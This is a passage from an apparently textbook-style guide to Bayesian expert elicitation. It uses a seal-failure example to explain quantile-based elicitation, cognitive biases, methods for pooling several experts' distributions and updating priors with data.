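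a + b = (1 − 0.143) / (0.143 − 0.10) = 20

The result is sensitive to the expert's second answer, since 0.13 would give 29 seals and 0.16 would give 14. Some experts dislike stating probabilities. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) describes a method by Casement and Kahle in which the expert only picks the more believable pictures from sets of hypothetical future samples.

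Bockting agrees with the usual advice to prefer predictive questions but would not rule out asking directly about parameters. An expert who has read several earlier trials of similar drugs may know a good deal about the size of an effect.

### Four ways of asking

Hardly anyone can draw a whole probability distribution accurately, so the facilitator asks for a few of its features. The mean is a poor choice because people's estimates of it drift towards the median when a distribution is lopsided, as the engineer's is. The standard deviation is worse because most people have no feeling for the difference between, say, 0.05 and 0.08. With a mean of 0.10, the first corresponds to a Beta prior worth 35 seals of data and the second to one worth 13.

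The usual alternatives ask for quantiles or for probabilities:

| Method | What the facilitator asks for | Answers that agree with Beta(2,18) |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | The median, then the two quartiles | 0.09, then 0.05 and 0.14 |
| Fixed intervals | The probability of each of several ranges | 0.25 below 0.05; 0.33 from 0.05 to 0.10; 0.34 from 0.10 to 0.20; 0.08 above 0.20 |
| Roulette | Twenty chips on a grid of ranges, each 0.05 wide | 5, 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1 chips, starting from zero |
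| Low, high and best guess | A 90 per cent range and a single value | 0.02, 0.23 and 0.06 |

In bisection, the engineer repeatedly divides a range into two equally likely parts. The first division gives the median, the value for which they would be equally willing to bet that θ is below it or above it. If the median is 0.09, the facilitator then asks, "Suppose you learn that θ is below 0.09. Where would you divide the remaining range?" The answer is the lower quartile, and the same question about the upper half gives the upper quartile. As a final check, the engineer should find it equally likely that θ lies between the quartiles or outside them.

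With fixed intervals, the facilitator chooses the ranges and the expert supplies the probabilities. In the roulette method, the expert does this by placing chips in the intervals, here twenty chips worth 0.05 each. The expert can see the shape of the distribution as it builds up and move chips until it looks right. But the expert cannot give an interval a nonzero probability smaller than 0.05, so the method is crude for rare events.

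Asking for a low value, a high value and a best guess is the quickest method, but "best guess" is ambiguous. Under Beta(2,18) the most likely value of θ is 0.056, the median is 0.087 and the mean is 0.10, and an engineer might reasonably offer any of them. Cooke and colleagues discourage asking for a best guess alone, partly for this reason. In another version, the engineer gives the three values and then says how confident they are that the range contains the true value, so they do not have to fit the range to a percentage that someone else chose.

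### Fitting the curve and reading it back

Suppose the facilitator uses bisection and the engineer first gives quartiles of 0.07, 0.09 and 0.11. The analyst then looks for the Beta(a, b) distribution whose quartiles are closest to these answers, usually by minimising the sum of squared differences (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021, *Prior knowledge elicitation*). Beta(8, 80) fits well.

The facilitator then tells the engineer that this curve carries as much information as a record of 88 seals, and that it gives only about one chance in 500 that the new seal is worse than the old one. The engineer objects that a similar design did worse than its predecessor when the factory first made it, and says one chance in ten would be more accurate. The engineer therefore widens the quartiles to 0.05, 0.09 and 0.14.

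Beta(2,18) has quartiles of 0.051, 0.087 and 0.136, which agree with the new answers to two decimal places. The facilitator also reads back what this distribution implies. There is about one chance in 12 that the new seal is worse than the old. In a test of ten seals, the probability is 0.42 for no failures, 0.31 for one, 0.16 for two and 0.10 for three or more. The engineer accepts these figures, and Beta(2,18) becomes the prior.

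Three failures in ten would have moved the engineer's mean only from 0.091 to 0.112 under the first curve, but they move it from 0.10 to 0.167 under the revised one.

A Beta curve needs only two quartiles, but a careful facilitator asks for more than three judgements. If the engineer says that θ has a 0.30 chance of exceeding 0.15, the answer conflicts with the fitted curve, which gives 0.20. Either the engineer misjudged something or the Beta family has the wrong shape. Mikkola and colleagues consider such extra answers desirable because everyone's answers are imprecise, and a compromise between several is likely to be closer to what the expert thinks. Some methods treat the answers as noisy data. The analyst starts with a prior about the expert's opinion and updates it with each answer.

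At the end, the facilitator writes down the definition, the evidence the engineer read, both sets of answers and the reason for the change. Someone who thinks the engineer gave too much weight to one bad design can then object and see what the prior would have been without that design.

### Anchoring, availability and overconfidence

The engineer's first answers were too narrow, which is the most common fault in elicitation. Much of the advice on interviewing experts is meant to counter this and two other habits that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974.

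One of them is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen or heard and adjust it too little. In their best-known experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. A facilitator who opens by mentioning the old seal's 0.20 may therefore pull the engineer's answers upwards. The expert's own median can also be an anchor, so many facilitators ask for the highest and lowest plausible values first.

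Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people wrongly think that K is more often the first letter of an English word than the third, because words that start with K are easier to recall. An engineer who spent last week cleaning up after a burst seal is likely to overestimate the risk of bursts, which is a good reason to have the service records at hand.

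Overconfidence is the best measured of the three. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals to give 90 per cent intervals for the answers to 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half. Participants were told to expect about four misses. Their intervals contained the truth only 41 per cent of the time when the answer was a percentage, and 39 per cent when it was a quantity.

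Expertise barely improved coverage. On the percentage questions, the experts' intervals contained the truth 44 per cent of the time and the novices' 41 per cent. The experts' intervals were closer to the truth but also narrower, and these effects nearly cancelled out. On the quantity questions, the figures were 43 and 36 per cent. Another 136 students predicted that the experts' intervals would contain the truth about 75 per cent of the time on the percentage questions. So a company that consults an expert will probably get a better central estimate, but a range that is much too narrow.

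These questions were not the kind that the professionals answer at work, but specialists' intervals can also be too narrow in their own fields. McKenzie and colleagues review evidence that specialists in advertising, petroleum and money management gave 90 and 95 per cent intervals that typically contained the truth 40 to 60 per cent of the time. Currency forecasters did no better. One American manufacturer used its marketing staff's range of likely sales to decide the size of a new factory, which then could not meet demand.

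Professional auditors are the encouraging exception. Their 98 per cent intervals for account balances contained the true value 93 per cent of the time, and their 50 and 80 per cent intervals were, if anything, too wide. The experimenters had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers, much as a good facilitator would. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, so either the training or the auditors' experience may explain the result.

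Cooke and colleagues have the largest collection of results from real elicitations, in which 530 experts answered questions from their own fields and the true answers later became known. They tested the hypothesis that each expert's stated percentiles were right. About three quarters of the experts failed at the 5 per cent level, meaning that a record as poor as theirs would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if their percentiles were right. The other quarter passed, which is one reason to score experts before combining their judgements.

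Facilitators often avoid asking for extreme values such as the 1st and 99th percentiles, because people reason especially badly about very improbable events. They ask for quartiles instead and take the tails from the fitted curve. The tails then depend on the analyst's assumption about the curve's shape rather than on the expert's judgement, and that assumption can also affect the results.

### Does the method of asking matter?

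Only a few experiments have compared methods directly. Abbas and colleagues tested bisection against fixed intervals with 103 judges. Mikkola and colleagues report that the test found a "slight but consistent superiority" for bisection in accuracy and precision. Another experiment supported the roulette method's feasibility, validity and reliability, but it included only 12 people.

Pictures seem to help people who are not used to statistics. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions* (2014), a graphical method in which people fill bins was more accurate on 10 different measures than standard questions, even after the researchers cleaned up the answers to those questions as generously as they could. In an online experiment by Crosetto, clicking and dragging the shape of the distribution was faster and more accurate than typing in numbers, moving sliders or adjusting a ready-made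 curve.

In experiments like these the researchers know the right answer. Crosetto's participants, for example, had to reproduce distributions that the experimenter had set. The results therefore show how well people can enter a distribution, but little about whether an engineer's opinion of an untested seal is any good. Still, an awkward interface can distort a sound opinion. In *What Is The Best Way to Elicit Belief Distributions?*, Hu and Simmons (2020) set out to compare placing balls in bins with setting a slider for each bin. They later reported ten studies in *Different Methods Elicit Different Belief Distributions*, whose title gives the main result. Even experienced Bayesian statisticians can set different priors when they see a different visualisation, according to *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*.

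Bisection followed by a careful read-back is therefore a reasonable default. When there is time, the facilitator can also use a second method and discuss any differences between the two results with the expert.

### Finding a prior by simulation

For a single failure probability, the analyst can fit a curve in seconds. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, presents a software package for such cases, written mainly for clinical trials. It accepts quantiles, chips on a grid, or a mean and a standard deviation, and fits any of six families of distribution. For a drug's response rate with mean m = 0.35 and standard deviation s = 0.10, for example, it uses the formula

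a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1 = 21.75

and splits the total in proportion to the mean, which gives Beta(7.6, 14.1). The package can also combine experts, compare the prior with data and write a report for regulators. An older package, SHELF, handles the questioning and some of the combining but not the other steps. This makes the analyst's work easier to repeat and inspect. Penn demonstrates it on an invented trial, however, and a tidy report cannot repair a poor interview.

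A prior is harder to find for a model with several parameters, particularly when the expert has talked only about observations. The software package *elicito* searches for one by trial and error. The analyst specifies the model and the questions, and the program starts with an arbitrary prior, draws parameter values from it, simulates data and computes the answers that the prior implies. It then measures the gap between these answers and the expert's, changes the prior a little to reduce the gap, and repeats this hundreds of times. For the seals, it might start with Beta(5,5), under which the median number of failures in ten is five. If the engineer's median is one, the program moves the prior towards smaller values of θ. The expert's statements can be of almost any kind, including quantiles of the outcome, facts about a parameter or the share of the variation that the model should explain.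 The program combines the gaps for all the statements into a weighted sum and reduces that.

An analyst who does not want to assume a Beta or any other standard shape can use a normalizing flow, as *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (Bockting, Radev and Bürkner, 2024) does. The flow starts from a simple bell curve and distorts it through a chain of reversible steps controlled by neural networks. The result can take almost any shape, and it can also express opinions about how the parameters are related. For instance, the expert may think that the effect of pressure is smaller if the failure rate at low pressure turns out higher than expected. This flexibility can require many adjustable numbers, and in one test the prior for a model with only two parameters had 202,776 of them.

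Bockting and colleagues tested the method with a simulated expert, a program that answered from a prior they had chosen. In all four cases the method found priors that reproduced the answers well. This is a sensible first test because the right answers are known, but real experts can be tired, inconsistent or overconfident. The program also answered questions about correlations between parameters, which Bockting concedes are hard for people to interpret. A fit took 7 to 15 minutes on a graphics processor, and an earlier version restricted to standard distribution shapes took 30 to 90 minutes on ordinary processors. Both are too slow for the facilitator to read the result back in the same conversation.

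### Many priors fit the same answers

A more basic difficulty is that an expert's answers rarely determine a single prior, however fast the software is. This is true even for the seals. A lognormal curve, which is also lopsided but has a longer right-hand tail, can have quartiles of 0.054, 0.087 and 0.141. These match the engineer's answers when rounded to two decimal places, so the bisection gives no reason to prefer one curve over the other.

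The two curves differ where the engineer gave no judgement. The probability that θ exceeds 0.30 is 0.010 under Beta(2,18) and 0.043 under the lognormal curve. The test results, three failures in ten, fell in that region, so the choice of curve affects the conclusion. The posterior mean is 0.167 with the Beta prior and 0.188 with the lognormal, and the probability that the new seal is better than the old one is 0.72 and 0.62 respectively. Asking the engineer how likely a failure probability above 0.30 is would help. If the answer is about one chance in 100, the Beta curve is the better description.

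In larger models, a much wider range of priors can fit the expert's answers, especially if all the answers concern observations. Rerunning the simulation from a different starting point then gives a different prior that fits equally well. Bockting and colleagues recommend doing this on purpose. They ran each case 30 times and suggest showing the expert the resulting priors and letting them reject any that look absurd. If several remain, the analyst can choose one or average them, giving more weight to those that fit best. If many look absurd, the facilitator has not asked enough questions. The analyst can also add a rule for choosing among equally good fits, such as Manderson and Goudie's rule of choosing the prior with the larger variance.

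A single run can be misleading. Bockting points out that if the answers contain no useful information, the earlier version of the method returns the random values it started with. These would produce a smooth curve that looks like an expert's prior but does not reflect the expert's judgement.

Having several priors may not be a failure. Robert Winkler, who did some of the first work on elicitation in the 1960s, argued that nobody has one true prior, only a set of equally acceptable ones. On that view, the analyst should find out whether these priors lead to different decisions. They might for the seals, since a cautious company could accept a 0.72 chance of improvement but refuse a 0.62 chance.

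### Why few analysts do it

Statisticians have studied elicitation for about sixty years, but most people who fit Bayesian models still don't use it. They usually choose priors from published recommendations and their own experience, and adjust them as they go. Mikkola and colleagues give three reasons why elicitation isn't used more, and consider them about equally important.

The first obstacle is technical. Most methods work for only one kind of model, and few cope with many parameters. One way of describing how ten parameters vary together requires 55 numbers, which is too many to ask an expert for, and few experts could judge them. A practical obstacle is that elicitation software is usually separate from the programs in which people build their models. Someone using Stan, a popular program for Bayesian analysis, cannot elicit priors for a model from within it. According to *PriorWeaver*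 (2025), existing tools are also mainly for analysts who already know Bayesian methods, not for the experts whose knowledge they are meant to collect. PriorWeaver lets the user build an imaginary dataset that looks realistic to them, and derives the priors from that.

The third reason is that elicitation has no famous success. Testing its value would mean recruiting busy specialists to build realistic models with and without it, perhaps over months, and few people will fund that unless they already believe in the benefits. Scientists who distrust subjective priors are also easier to persuade with simple examples, which leave elicitation out. Mikkola and colleagues suggest that one prominent success could change this, and that the Stan models that estimated how well government measures slowed the spread of COVID-19 were the sort of project that might have provided it. They acknowledge that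 much of this diagnosis comes from their own experience with users, not from systematic evidence.

Another, simpler explanation is that an interview takes several hours of an expert's time, which would be wasted if the company could test 1,000 seals instead.

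## Choosing and combining several experts

The engineer who favours the new seal knows its materials and design. The mechanic who services the pumps has seen seals fail because someone fitted them badly or ran a pump dry. A company that consults only one of them will miss what the other knows, but if it consults both, it will have two distributions for θ and need a single prior.

### Whom to ask

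O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recommends four to eight experts. That is usually enough to cover the range of opinion in a field, and more people tend to lengthen the discussion without adding knowledge. The 33 professional studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) review in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* had panels of 4 to 21 people, and one earlier study had 77.

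Reputation is a poor guide to who will judge uncertainty well. Roger Cooke, who has scored hundreds of experts on questions with known answers, writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. If the experts are going to meet, O'Hagan advises against inviting someone whose mind is made up, however eminent, and suggests asking that person for a written opinion that the panel can read. He would also avoid pairing a junior expert with a boss they will defer to. Neither problem arises if the experts answer separately without meeting.

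Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the people who know most about a product often work for its maker. Organisers usually ask experts to declare their interests. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, suggest doing this on the consent form that experts sign beforehand. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which O'Hagan developed with Jeremy Oakley, includes the declarations in the written record of the session. The record also summarises the discussion without naming who made each point. This lets people speak freely, but a reader cannot tell whether the argument for a low failure rate came from an employee of the product's maker.

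Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, warn that experts with no declared conflict may still overestimate the chance of an outcome they would like, or attend mainly to evidence that fits what they already think. For the seals, the company could read the supplier's test data and comments but leave the judging to people who gain nothing from the sale.

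### Pooling by formula

Suppose the mechanic's elicited distribution is Beta(6,14), with a mean of 0.30, and the engineer's is still Beta(2,18), with a mean of 0.10. Each opinion carries as much information as testing 20 seals, and the company has no reason to trust one more than the other.

The simplest formula is the linear pool, which averages the two curves:

p(θ) = ½ p₁(θ) + ½ p₂(θ)

The logarithmic pool multiplies them instead, after raising each to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1:

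p(θ) ∝ p₁(θ)^½ × p₂(θ)^½

For Beta distributions, logarithmic pooling with equal weights averages the parameters, so pooling Beta(2,18) and Beta(6,14) gives Beta(4,16).

| | Engineer | Mechanic | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Probability that θ is below 0.05 | 0.25 | under 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
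| Probability that θ is below 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Probability that θ is above 0.40 | under 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Mean after 3 failures in 10 | 0.167 | 0.300 | 0.268 | 0.233 |

The two pools have the same mean, and both give the new seal a slightly better than even chance of beating the old one, but they handle the experts' disagreement differently. The variance of the linear pool is the average of the two experts' variances, 0.0071, plus the variance between their means, 0.0100. The total is 0.0171, a standard deviation of 0.13. The disagreement adds to the uncertainty, as it should if one expert may be right and the other wrong. A Beta distribution with this mean and spread would carry only as much information as data on about eight seals.

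The logarithmic pool gives most weight to values that both experts find plausible. It still carries as much information as data on 20 seals, just as it would if the experts had agreed, and it puts only a quarter as much probability on failure rates above 0.40 as the linear pool does. If any expert gives a range zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too, whatever the others think. A company that fears a disastrous seal should therefore prefer the linear pool, especially since individual experts tend to be overconfident.

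The logarithmic pool has the clear advantage that the analyst can pool the opinions before or after the test and get the same result, here Beta(7,23) with a mean of 0.233. With the linear pool, the order matters. Pooling first and then updating gives a mean of 0.268, because three failures in ten are about three times as probable under the mechanic's distribution as under the engineer's, which raises the mechanic's weight from 0.50 to 0.76. Updating each expert's distribution separately and then averaging with equal weights gives 0.233. However, the linear pool's probability for any event is always the average of the experts' probabilities, which is not true of the logarithmic pool. O'Hagan cites a 1985 result by Simon French that no fixed pooling rule can satisfy two reasonable requirements of consistency at once.

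A third method, averaging the experts' quantiles, is popular because it is easy, but it can give badly misleading results. Cooke and colleagues give the example of one expert whose 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider almost impossible. In 18 of the 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found that a statistical test rejected the accuracy of the quantile averages at the 5 per cent level.

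### Agreeing through discussion

Combining experts' estimates with a formula doesn't show why they disagree. If the mechanic expects more failures because fitters often damage seals, and the engineer knows that the new design is hard to fit incorrectly, a short conversation would be more useful than any average.

A SHELF session begins with each expert privately giving a plausible range, a median and two quartiles, as in bisection. The facilitator shows everyone's answers to the group and asks for reasons, with reference to an evidence file they have all read. Because the experts will still hold different opinions after the discussion, the facilitator asks the group to judge what a rational impartial observer, nicknamed RIO, would believe after seeing the first answers and hearing the discussion. RIO would see some merit in every opinion but give more weight to the better arguments.

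Any combined distribution raises the question of whose opinion it represents, and O'Hagan's answer is RIO. A pool of the engineer's and mechanic's curves does not represent the belief of either of them, or of anyone else, whereas the SHELF result at least describes a belief that RIO, an imaginary person, could hold. O'Hagan says that in his experience experts have never failed to agree on RIO's distribution. But the people in the room still decide what RIO believes, and their agreement does not show that the distribution is accurate.

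O'Hagan illustrates the method with a session he ran in July 2014 for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health, changing some details for publication. Five experts, including an epidemiologist and a director of public health, considered how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. Training, a practice question and a review of the evidence took all morning. At the group stage, the facilitator names three values and asks how probable RIO would think it that the true value lies above or below each, because asking for RIO's median tends to make people haggle between their own medians. The group gave a probability of 0.2 to a rise of more than 4 per cent, although only one of the five had privately given it a probability below 0.25. The written record omits the experts' reasons for this answer, and O'Hagan concedes that a reader could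 rightly doubt the figure.

Such a change can be a sign of groupthink, the tendency of a group to settle on what everyone finds acceptable and become overconfident in it. Senior or talkative people can also dominate. The facilitator has to draw out the quiet ones, stop repetition, and challenge a group whose final distribution is narrower than its discussion justifies. O'Hagan considers this skill no less important than the experts' knowledge. According to the SHELF website, however, an untrained facilitator who follows the documents carefully should be able to run a competent session.

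The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has experts discuss their estimates but does not ask them to agree. Hemming describes the steps in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. A diverse group of experts studies the problem separately and gives private estimates. They compare their answers, discuss the differences with a facilitator, and each give a second estimate anonymously. The analyst then combines the second estimates with a formula. Experts can therefore keep their own views after the discussion, and junior experts can disagree with their boss without anyone knowing.

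Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested this remotely with 76 people of varying expertise. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups, which estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and later compared the estimates with what happened. They report that the protocol improved the judgements.

In the older Delphi method, experts answer in rounds without meeting, and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. This is cheap but leaves little chance to correct misunderstandings. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a version that asked for probabilities, it emailed detailed instructions, and the answers showed that the experts had either not read the instructions or not understood them.

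O'Hagan thinks no one can yet say which protocol is the most accurate. No one has made a fair comparison, which would require randomly assigning many real experts to protocols, asking them about quantities whose true values later become known, and repeating this many times.

### Weighting experts by their scores

Equal weights make sense if nobody knows who the better judges are. In Cooke's classical model, the analyst tests the experts to find out. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For the seals, the analyst might ask how many of last year's gaskets failed. Where no close match exists, analysts use questions about related problems. Hanea and Nane note that in a study of how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently reached, the test questions concerned other pairings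 of parasite and oyster.

For every question, the expert gives a 5, a 50 and a 95 per cent quantile. These divide the possible values into four intervals, and over many questions an accurate expert would find 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers in them. The calibration score measures how far the actual shares depart from these. With M questions, actual shares s and expected shares p, the analyst calculates

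2M × Σ s ln(s/p)

adding up over the four intervals. This is zero when the shares match perfectly. The calibration score is the probability that an accurate expert would get a value at least this large by chance, taken from a standard approximation called the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose that the true answers to ten questions fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 across the intervals. Six are outside the expert's 90 per cent ranges, where an accurate expert would expect one. The formula gives

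20 × [0.6 ln(0.30/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.20/0.45)] = 15.0

and a calibration score of about 0.002. Another expert has all ten answers inside the ranges, divided 0, 5, 5 and 0. The formula gives 20 × ln(0.50/0.45) = 2.1, and the score is about 0.55. Those ranges may be too wide, but ten questions cannot show it, because an accurate expert would catch all ten answers 35 per cent of the time. The best possible score with ten questions is 0.83, for a 1, 4, 4, 1 split.

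Very wide ranges are likely to contain the true value but aren't very useful, so an information score rewards narrow ones. It measures how far an expert's distribution departs from a flat one over the range the whole panel considers possible. For a percentage between 0 and 100, Hanea and Nane calculate that quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. If the expert with six misses typically gives the narrower quantiles and the expert with none gives the wider ones, their products are about 0.002 and 0.30, so the first gets less than 1 per cent of the weight. Calibration scores often vary by factors of thousands and information scores rarely by more than a few times, so narrow quantiles cannot make up for poor calibration. The analyst can also give zero weight to everyone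 below a cut-off, chosen so that the pooled distribution itself scores best. The analyst then uses the weights in a linear pool.

Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into small differences in score. In one of their examples, two experts give the same ranges for ten questions, but four of one expert's medians exactly equal the true answers. The formula counts all four in the interval below the median, so that expert scores 0.39 instead of 0.83. The chi-squared approximation is also poor with only ten questions. They recommend at least 15, although the original advice was eight to ten.

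### Do the weights improve the answer?

Testing performance weights on the same questions used to set them overstates how well they work. Tested this way, they beat equal weights in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80 per cent of each study's test questions and scored the pools on the rest, averaging over every way of dividing the questions. Performance weights then had the higher product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be 0.001.

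Cooke and colleagues extended the collection to 49 studies, and performance weights outperformed equal weights in 42. The gain came entirely from information, because performance weights produced narrower distributions. They were slightly less well calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 on the held-back questions, against 0.54 for equal weights. The case for them therefore depends on accepting the product of the calibration and information scores as the right measure. A company that mainly fears being surprised might prefer the wider, better-calibrated equal-weight pool.

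The collection also shows that pooling helps a great deal, even with equal weights. About three quarters of individual experts fail the calibration test at the 5 per cent level, but Hanea and Nane report that only about 7 per cent of 222 pooled distributions failed it. A third of those pooled distributions used equal weights.

The results for single-number predictions are similar. When 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, the average of their medians was 533, but the medians of the pooled distributions were close to the true number, 200. Across 570 predictions, the typical error of averaged medians was 1.46 times that of the median of an equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times that of the median of a performance-weighted one. Cooke and colleagues call the second figure a 65 per cent improvement, although it means that the error shrank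 by about 39 per cent. The equally weighted pool's error was only about 13 per cent larger than the performance-weighted pool's, even though the analysts had computed the weights from the same questions. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for whole distributions and pooling them.

The most common objection to performance weights is that they do not predict well on new questions. Robert Clemen tested this by removing one question at a time, recomputing the weights and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng did the same for 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but not when they extended the work to 40.

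Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 probability of heads, another gives it 0.2, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Both experts predicted the tosses equally well, so they get equal weight and their pooled probability of heads is 0.5. If one tail is removed, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the pooled probability of the missing tail is only 0.32. The same happens whichever toss is removed, and over all ten tosses the method looks about 100 times worse than it is.

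That explains part of the poor performance, but it also shows that a few questions can greatly change the weights. In one study with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the analysts recomputed the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%.

Another possibility is that differences between experts are mostly luck, in which case weighting them is pointless. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took each test question and randomly assigned the panel's answers to imaginary experts, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of everyone's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of 49 panels. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should be among the top 5 per cent of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in 20. They estimate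 that luck could be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

O'Hagan's more basic objection is that all these comparisons concern the test questions, not the quantities that the studies were meant to estimate. Colson and Cooke accept this but point out that those quantities are rarely observed, which is why experts were consulted. The method therefore assumes that a person who is good at the test questions will be good at the real one, which is more believable when the test questions resemble the real one.

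O'Hagan also doubts that people can judge 5 and 95 per cent quantiles. He asked people on a course to imagine driving a taxi to Heathrow Airport and to give an upper limit for the journey time. The average answer was about 90 minutes, whether he first asked for a limit they were 95 per cent confident of or one they were "almost sure" of. Cooke's defenders can answer that the calibration score detects bad tail judgements, although the experts' tails still enter the final pool.

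Performance weights are therefore worth the effort when good test questions exist and the panel's scores differ widely. Colson and Cooke suggest checking each study separately and using equal weights if the performance weights do worse on held-back questions. Without time to write test questions, an equally weighted linear pool is a sound choice.

### Experts' opinions as data

Every pool leaves out something that a sensible listener would consider, which is how the experts came by their opinions. Someone who thinks of the opinions as evidence can use Bayes' rule on them:

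p(θ | opinions) ∝ p(θ) × p(opinions | θ)

The prior here belongs to the person who has to decide, such as the company's manager. The likelihood describes how the experts' statements tend to relate to the truth. If the manager knows that the engineer's past estimates were usually about half the rate that later occurred, the manager includes this in the likelihood and treats an estimate of 0.10 as evidence for a rate nearer 0.20. The resulting distribution is the manager's own.

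In the simplest case, the manager has no opinion of their own and treats each expert's distribution as a record of seals. The engineer's Beta(2,18) stands for 2 failures among 20 seals, and the mechanic's Beta(6,14) for 6 among another 20. Adding the records gives 8 failures among 40, or Beta(8,32). The mean is 0.20, as in both pools, but the standard deviation is 0.06, smaller than either expert's. Two separate bodies of evidence should leave the manager better informed than one, and neither pool reflects this.

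But the experts may have learned from the same source. Suppose both had read a service report on ten seals, two of which failed, and that this report accounts for half of each opinion. The manager would then have counted those ten seals twice. Subtracting them once leaves 6 failures among 30 seals, or Beta(6,24), with a standard deviation of 0.07. If both opinions had come entirely from the same records, the second expert would have added no information.

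Correlated errors greatly reduce the benefit of a larger panel. If every expert's error has the same variance and any two errors have correlation ρ, then the average of n experts' estimates is as accurate as the average from n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand to just under two.

To do this properly for a panel of five, the manager must judge 20 numbers: the size and direction of each person's typical error, the spread of each person's errors, and ten correlations. There is usually little to base them on. Test questions can help, because they show whether the same people are wrong in the same direction. The evidence from past panels is limited but mildly reassuring. Cooke and colleagues cite work by Kevin Wilson and Malcolm Farrow on the older studies, which found that very few experts made errors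 that were strongly correlated between questions.

Discussion methods can also lead to counting the same evidence more than once. SHELF gives everyone the same file of evidence, so five experts who agree may all be repeating its contents. O'Hagan tells facilitators that two people making the same argument do not make it twice as valid. Before the engineer and the mechanic see each other's answers, a facilitator can ask which records each of them relied on. If both name the same service report, the manager knows to count that report only once.

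## Putting the elicited distribution into a model

Elicitation and pooling give the company a distribution for θ. Before using Bayes' rule to combine it with data, the modeller must still decide, among other things, how to do the calculation, how θ relates to other unknown quantities, and how far to trust the experts if the data contradict them.

### When the update is arithmetic

The seal calculation needed only addition because a Beta prior multiplied by the likelihood of counted failures gives another Beta distribution. Statisticians call such a prior conjugate to the likelihood. For events counted over time, the conjugate prior is a Gamma distribution, a curve over positive numbers with settings a and b and mean a/b. Suppose an engineer's opinion about leaks per 1,000 running hours fits Gamma(2,10), with a mean of 0.20, and the pumps then leak five times in 10,000 hours. The posterior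 is Gamma(2+5, 10+10), with a mean of 0.35. If a seal can survive, drip or burst, the analyst can use a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two outcomes.

This arithmetic is easy to check, but the analyst chose the shape of the prior for convenience. Conjugate priors do not have heavy tails, so the posterior is always a compromise between the prior and the data (*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools*, 2019). If six of the ten seals had failed, the engineer's Beta(2,18) would have become Beta(8,22), whose mean of 0.267 is far from both the engineer's prior mean of 0.1 and the test's failure rate of 0.6.

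### When the update needs simulation

Most models have no conjugate prior. For example, if the log odds of failure rise with pressure, no standard prior for the model's parameters gives a posterior from the same family. The posterior is then hard to calculate, because p(data), the divisor in Bayes' rule, is a sum over every possible combination of the unknowns. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids calculating that sum by drawing a large sample from the posterior.

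In the simplest version, a program starts at some value of θ, proposes a random step to a nearby value, and computes the prior times the likelihood at both. It moves if the product is higher at the new value. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old one, and stays where it is if it doesn't move. The divisor p(data) is the same for both values, so it cancels. With the engineer's prior and three failures in ten, the ratio for a step from 0.15 to 0.25 is 0.38, so the program takes that step 38 per cent of the time when it is proposed, and always takes the reverse one. Over many thousands of steps, it visits each value in proportion to its posterior probability. It would spend about 72 per cent of its time below 0.20, which matches the exact answer. Analysts usually run several of these sequences, called chains, from different starting points, because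 chains that settle in different places have not run for long enough.

Simulation also lets the analyst use an expert's opinion about an observable quantity without first finding a prior that matches it. Cooney and White (2023), in *Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models*, do this with a few extra lines of code. For each set of parameter values the program tries, the code calculates the implied median survival time and lowers that set's score if the expert considers the time implausible.

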